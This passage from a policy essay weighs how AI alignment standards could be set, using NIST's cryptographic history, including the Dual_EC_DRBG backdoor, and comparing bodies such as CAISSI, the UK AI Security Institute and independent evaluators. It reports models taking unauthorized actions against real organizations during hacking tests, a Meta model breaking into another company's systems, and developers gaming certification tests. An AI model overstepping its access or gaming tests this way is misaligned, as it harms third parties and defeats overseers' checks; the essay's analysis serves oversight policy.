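A better compromise would be to separate the parts that change slowly from those that change quickly. The rules of the attack game, the way testers report results and the format for sending text from a product to its monitor could stay the same for many years. Monitors and training methods could enter yearly rounds, with approvals that expire after perhaps 18 months unless the method passes again with current models. A common format would give a company a form of agility, because it could replace an expired monitor without rebuilding its product. It would also have to disconnect the old monitor, or an attacker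 might find a way to route requests through it.

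## Who could set and withdraw the standards

The sixth premise of the case for alignment standards is that a trusted body can renew or refuse approvals when they expire. NIST does this in cryptography, although it badly damaged its reputation in the process.

### Why companies follow NIST's standards

Much of NIST's influence comes from government purchasing, because a company that wants to sell to federal agencies has to follow the standard and pay a laboratory to test its product. Few companies want to maintain a second version for everyone else, so banks and hospitals usually get the same algorithms, even though NIST cannot tell a private bank which cipher to use.

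Other countries use NIST's standards too, which purchasing rules don't explain. The open competitions are probably a bigger reason. Two Belgians designed AES, and anyone could read the attacks on their cipher and its rivals, so foreign governments did not have to rely on NIST's judgement.

NIST has limited power to end the use of an algorithm. It told agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 years before most websites stopped using it, and the websites changed mainly because browser makers threatened to reject their certificates. A body that withdrew alignment techniques would also need help from organizations that control something developers want, such as government contracts or space in data centres.

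### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption requires random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, $P$ and $Q$. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is supposed to be infeasible. At each step, the generator used its secret state $s_i$ to compute an output $r_i$ and a new state:

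$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P)$$

Here $x$ means a point's first coordinate. The generator also dropped 16 bits from each output.

NIST did not explain how anyone had chosen $P$ and $Q$. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed why this mattered. Suppose the person who picked the points knew a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover the point $s_i Q$. Multiplying it by $d$ gives

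$$d(s_i Q) = s_i(dQ) = s_i P$$

and the first coordinate of that point is the generator's next state. From then on, the person could predict every number the generator produced, including encryption keys. Nobody else could do this, or even tell whether anyone knew $d$.

NIST kept the generator in its standard for years after this warning. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had tried to weaken encryption standards. Journalists later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published $d$, so the back door is strongly suspected but not proven.

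Product validation made the problem worse. The standard let users generate their own points, but the OpenSSL project found that a module had to use the default points to pass validation. OpenSSL's own version of the generator passed even though a bug stopped it from working at all. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own $Q$, and an intruder had replaced that point, so others can evidently exploit a design that gives one party secret access.

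NIST advised against using the generator within days of the 2013 reports and reopened the standard for comment. It removed the generator from a draft revision of the standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. An outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published a full account of how it develops cryptographic standards, with transparency and openness first among its principles.

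Publishing the standard let outsiders find the problem in about a year, but NIST had no firm obligation to answer them. An AI standards body should be required to publish a response, by a set deadline, to any credible report that a technique has failed.

### The unexplained seeds of NIST's elliptic curves

The NSA also supplied the numbers behind NIST's elliptic curves, including P-256, for a standard adopted in 2000. Each curve has an equation of the form

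$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$$

and its designers derived $b$ by hashing a number called a seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which shows that the designers did not pick $b$ directly. But they could have tried many seeds. If the NSA had known a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have found a weak one after about a million attempts, which is very little work for a computer.

The NSA never explained the seeds, and one of its employees recalled that they came from a joke phrase. People spent years looking for the phrase. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. This finding makes a deliberate back door much less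 plausible, but the curves could still have a natural weakness of the kind people suspect after the secret discoveries of December 2026.

Some cryptographers' earlier suspicions that DES had been sabotaged also turned out to be wrong. IBM's designers had chosen parts of the cipher to resist a type of attack that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990, and they kept their reasons secret at the NSA's request.

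DES, the elliptic curves and Dual_EC_DRBG thus all contained unexplained numbers, and outsiders could not tell at the time which to distrust. A short record of how each number was chosen would have prevented decades of suspicion about the first two and might have exposed the third. An AI standard involves many more such choices, including test prompts, judge models and pass marks. Its publisher should record who proposed each one, what alternatives they tried and why they chose it.

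### The state of the US centre

The obvious American candidate is a small centre within NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, including in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits tests by the centre and its British counterpart with concrete improvements to its own systems.

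However, the centre is poorly equipped to set standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

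Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an earlier report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both may happen, and as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no good way to check whether its findings have changed.

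### The unpublished federal framework

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public had not seen the framework by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it, so outsiders know about it mostly from leaks.

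Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk". Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days of review. Various officials conduct the review, with no single agency in charge, and models with published weights are exempt. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), the underlying presidential order lets the NSA director decide which models qualify and the government classify the benchmarks.

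Secrecy has some justification. A detailed test of hacking ability might help criminals, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Both are reasons to hide the test questions, as NIST did in TrojAI, but neither requires hiding the definitions or the procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that Nolan quotes, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

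The NSA's role also creates a conflict of interest similar to the one with Dual_EC_DRBG, because the agency may want to exploit an AI model's hacking skills as well as protect people from them. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that people should be able to see and question how AI is governed.

### Comparing the other candidates

The **UK AI Security Institute** has more money than CAISSI and publishes more. In July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while the institute was testing their hacking abilities with internet access on and some safeguards deliberately off. The incident is a reason to doubt the institute's test security, but the institute openly disclosed it and began building better controls. Like CAISSI, it needs companies' agreement to access unreleased models.

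**International standards bodies** have established procedures and are widely recognized. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI that has published standards on subjects such as robustness and bias. Both organizations work by consensus, which takes time, and neither has its own laboratory for testing advanced models.

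**Industry groups** include the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by AI companies, which identifies best practices. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation to write open criteria for checking AI products against standards. Its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. According to 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing their own standards body in September. OpenAI has promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". AI developers know the most about current models, but they would be judging their own methods.

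**Independent evaluators** are outside organizations that test models or inspect developers' practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a profession of such evaluators, with secure access to companies' private information. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Evaluators can make mistakes. Nolan reports that a testing company, Irregular, misconfigured an evaluation and gave a Meta model internet access, which the model used to break into another company's systems.

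| Body | Technical capacity | Independence | Access to models | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Small budget, but access to classified expertise | Weakened by White House involvement | By agreement, before release | None of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Much larger budget | Part of a government, separate from developers | By agreement, before release | None of its own |
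| ISO and its partner | Expert committees, no testing laboratory | Shared among many countries, with much industry participation | None of its own | Only through laws, contracts or buyers |
| Industry groups | The developers' own experts | Low | Whatever members share | Whatever members agree to |
| Independent evaluators | Strong in a few small teams | Depends on who pays and who can block a report | Sometimes deep, under contract | Mostly publicity |

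Nobody on this list has both a technical record like NIST's in cryptography and a way to make developers comply. The heads of the leading companies have suggested creating new bodies. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aircraft, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body that the industry funds and the government supervises, like the one for brokers in the United States. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. Sam Altman wants an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with access to markets and advanced models as the incentive to comply.

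Amodei's agency would solve the enforcement problem most directly. But its power to block a release would be dangerous without an agreed test of failure, because a company could not predict the decision or show that it was wrong. Hassabis's version gives the body time to gather evidence first. Its voluntary stage would need a fixed end date, or companies could prolong it indefinitely.

### What the law already requires

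California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that cover developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
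| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Test models, including with attacks; reduce serious risks; report incidents; secure the model | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The state laws put their main duties on large companies. New York's, for instance, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

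None of the four laws requires a particular alignment technique. They regulate the developer's process, which is easier to define than a training method. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to naming techniques. It gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering inputs and outputs and training a model to refuse, but developers may choose others. California requires companies to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so a good technical standard could influence developers there without a new law.

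Published frameworks do not guarantee much by themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the major companies had expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

### The case for technical standards

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung made the case for AI safety standards in an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They observe that American safety rules often originate outside government. Experts in an industry settle on good practices, a private organization turns some of them into a precise standard, and lawmakers then refer to that standard in law. If AI safety researchers have no standards ready when lawmakers act, the law may overlook their best methods.

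Standards could help even without a law. A small developer could adopt a written method without rediscovering it, and the public could compare companies against a common minimum. Competitors could work together on safety with less antitrust risk, because the law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting. An organization can also usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can a statute.

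The essay also lists drawbacks: industry employees fill many seats on standards committees, the procedures are slow, the public has little say, and a copy of a standard can cost hundreds of dollars. In a comment on the essay, someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards added that standards seldom influence the most advanced developers and mostly spread those developers' practices to everyone else. That would still help smaller companies with refusal training or monitoring, but it would do little about a new danger that appears first in the most capable models.

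### Standards that arrive too early

NIST's advice on passwords shows how a weak standard can last. In the early 2000s it recommended mixing character types in passwords and changing them regularly. Bill Burr, who wrote the guidance, had little data on how people chose passwords. Companies around the world adopted his rules, and many users responded with predictable changes, such as increasing the final number by one. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, and Burr said he regretted much of it.

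An alignment standard could easily delay the adoption of better techniques. If a regulator had required hard refusals in 2024, OpenAI might have needed permission to adopt safe-completion a year later, despite evidence that it was safer on ambiguous requests. Committees also tend to prefer uniformity, and if every developer used the same refusal-training method, one new attack could work on all their models.

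Supporters of standards can reply that waiting has drawbacks too, because developers are already choosing methods, often without outside review. O'Keefe and colleagues want an organization that can start or update a standard very quickly. If only a test had been binding, and not a technique, OpenAI would have been free to switch techniques. A binding test would not help much if the test were poor, so the first binding standards should cover narrow, measurable failures such as leaked card numbers.

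### Compliance in place of safety

A company that has passed an official test has less reason to look for failures that the test missed. It may also train its model on questions similar to those in the test, which raises the score without making the model much safer. The certificate may mislead customers too. For example, validated cryptography did not protect products from Heartbleed.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose combining technical requirements with a duty to search for problems, so completing a checklist would not be enough for a developer to conclude that a system is safe. They also want each standard to include an estimate of how much it reduces the worst risks. For most alignment techniques, an honest estimate would have a very wide range, but publishing it would at least discourage customers from treating a certificate as proof of safety. Legislators could add that a certificate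 does not protect developers from liability for dangers they knew about.

### Capture by large developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process, and they are among the strongest supporters of regulation. Small companies fear that the rules will entrench their larger rivals. Nolan reports that some developers of open models worry even about being exempt, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed.

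Evaluators have their own interests. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank possible improvements to AI security. Auditing protocols came seventh for importance, and specifications for expert red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells those services. Its reviewers were told to look for bias in the method and recommendations.

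Commercial interests affect cryptography too, since companies employ many of the people who design algorithms. But outsiders can check a published cipher without its designer's help, whereas they need the developer's permission to study a closed AI model. An AI company can therefore influence the evidence as well as the standards committee.

Some protections are straightforward. The body could publish its standards for free, limit how many seats developers hold, and exempt small companies whose models pose little risk. Access and payment need stricter rules. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their revenue, and the body could assign evaluators and pay them from that fund, so that no company chose or directly paid its own evaluator. Any developer seeking certification would have to give the evaluators access to the exact model it planned to release and let them publish their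 conclusions, redacting only details that would help an attacker.
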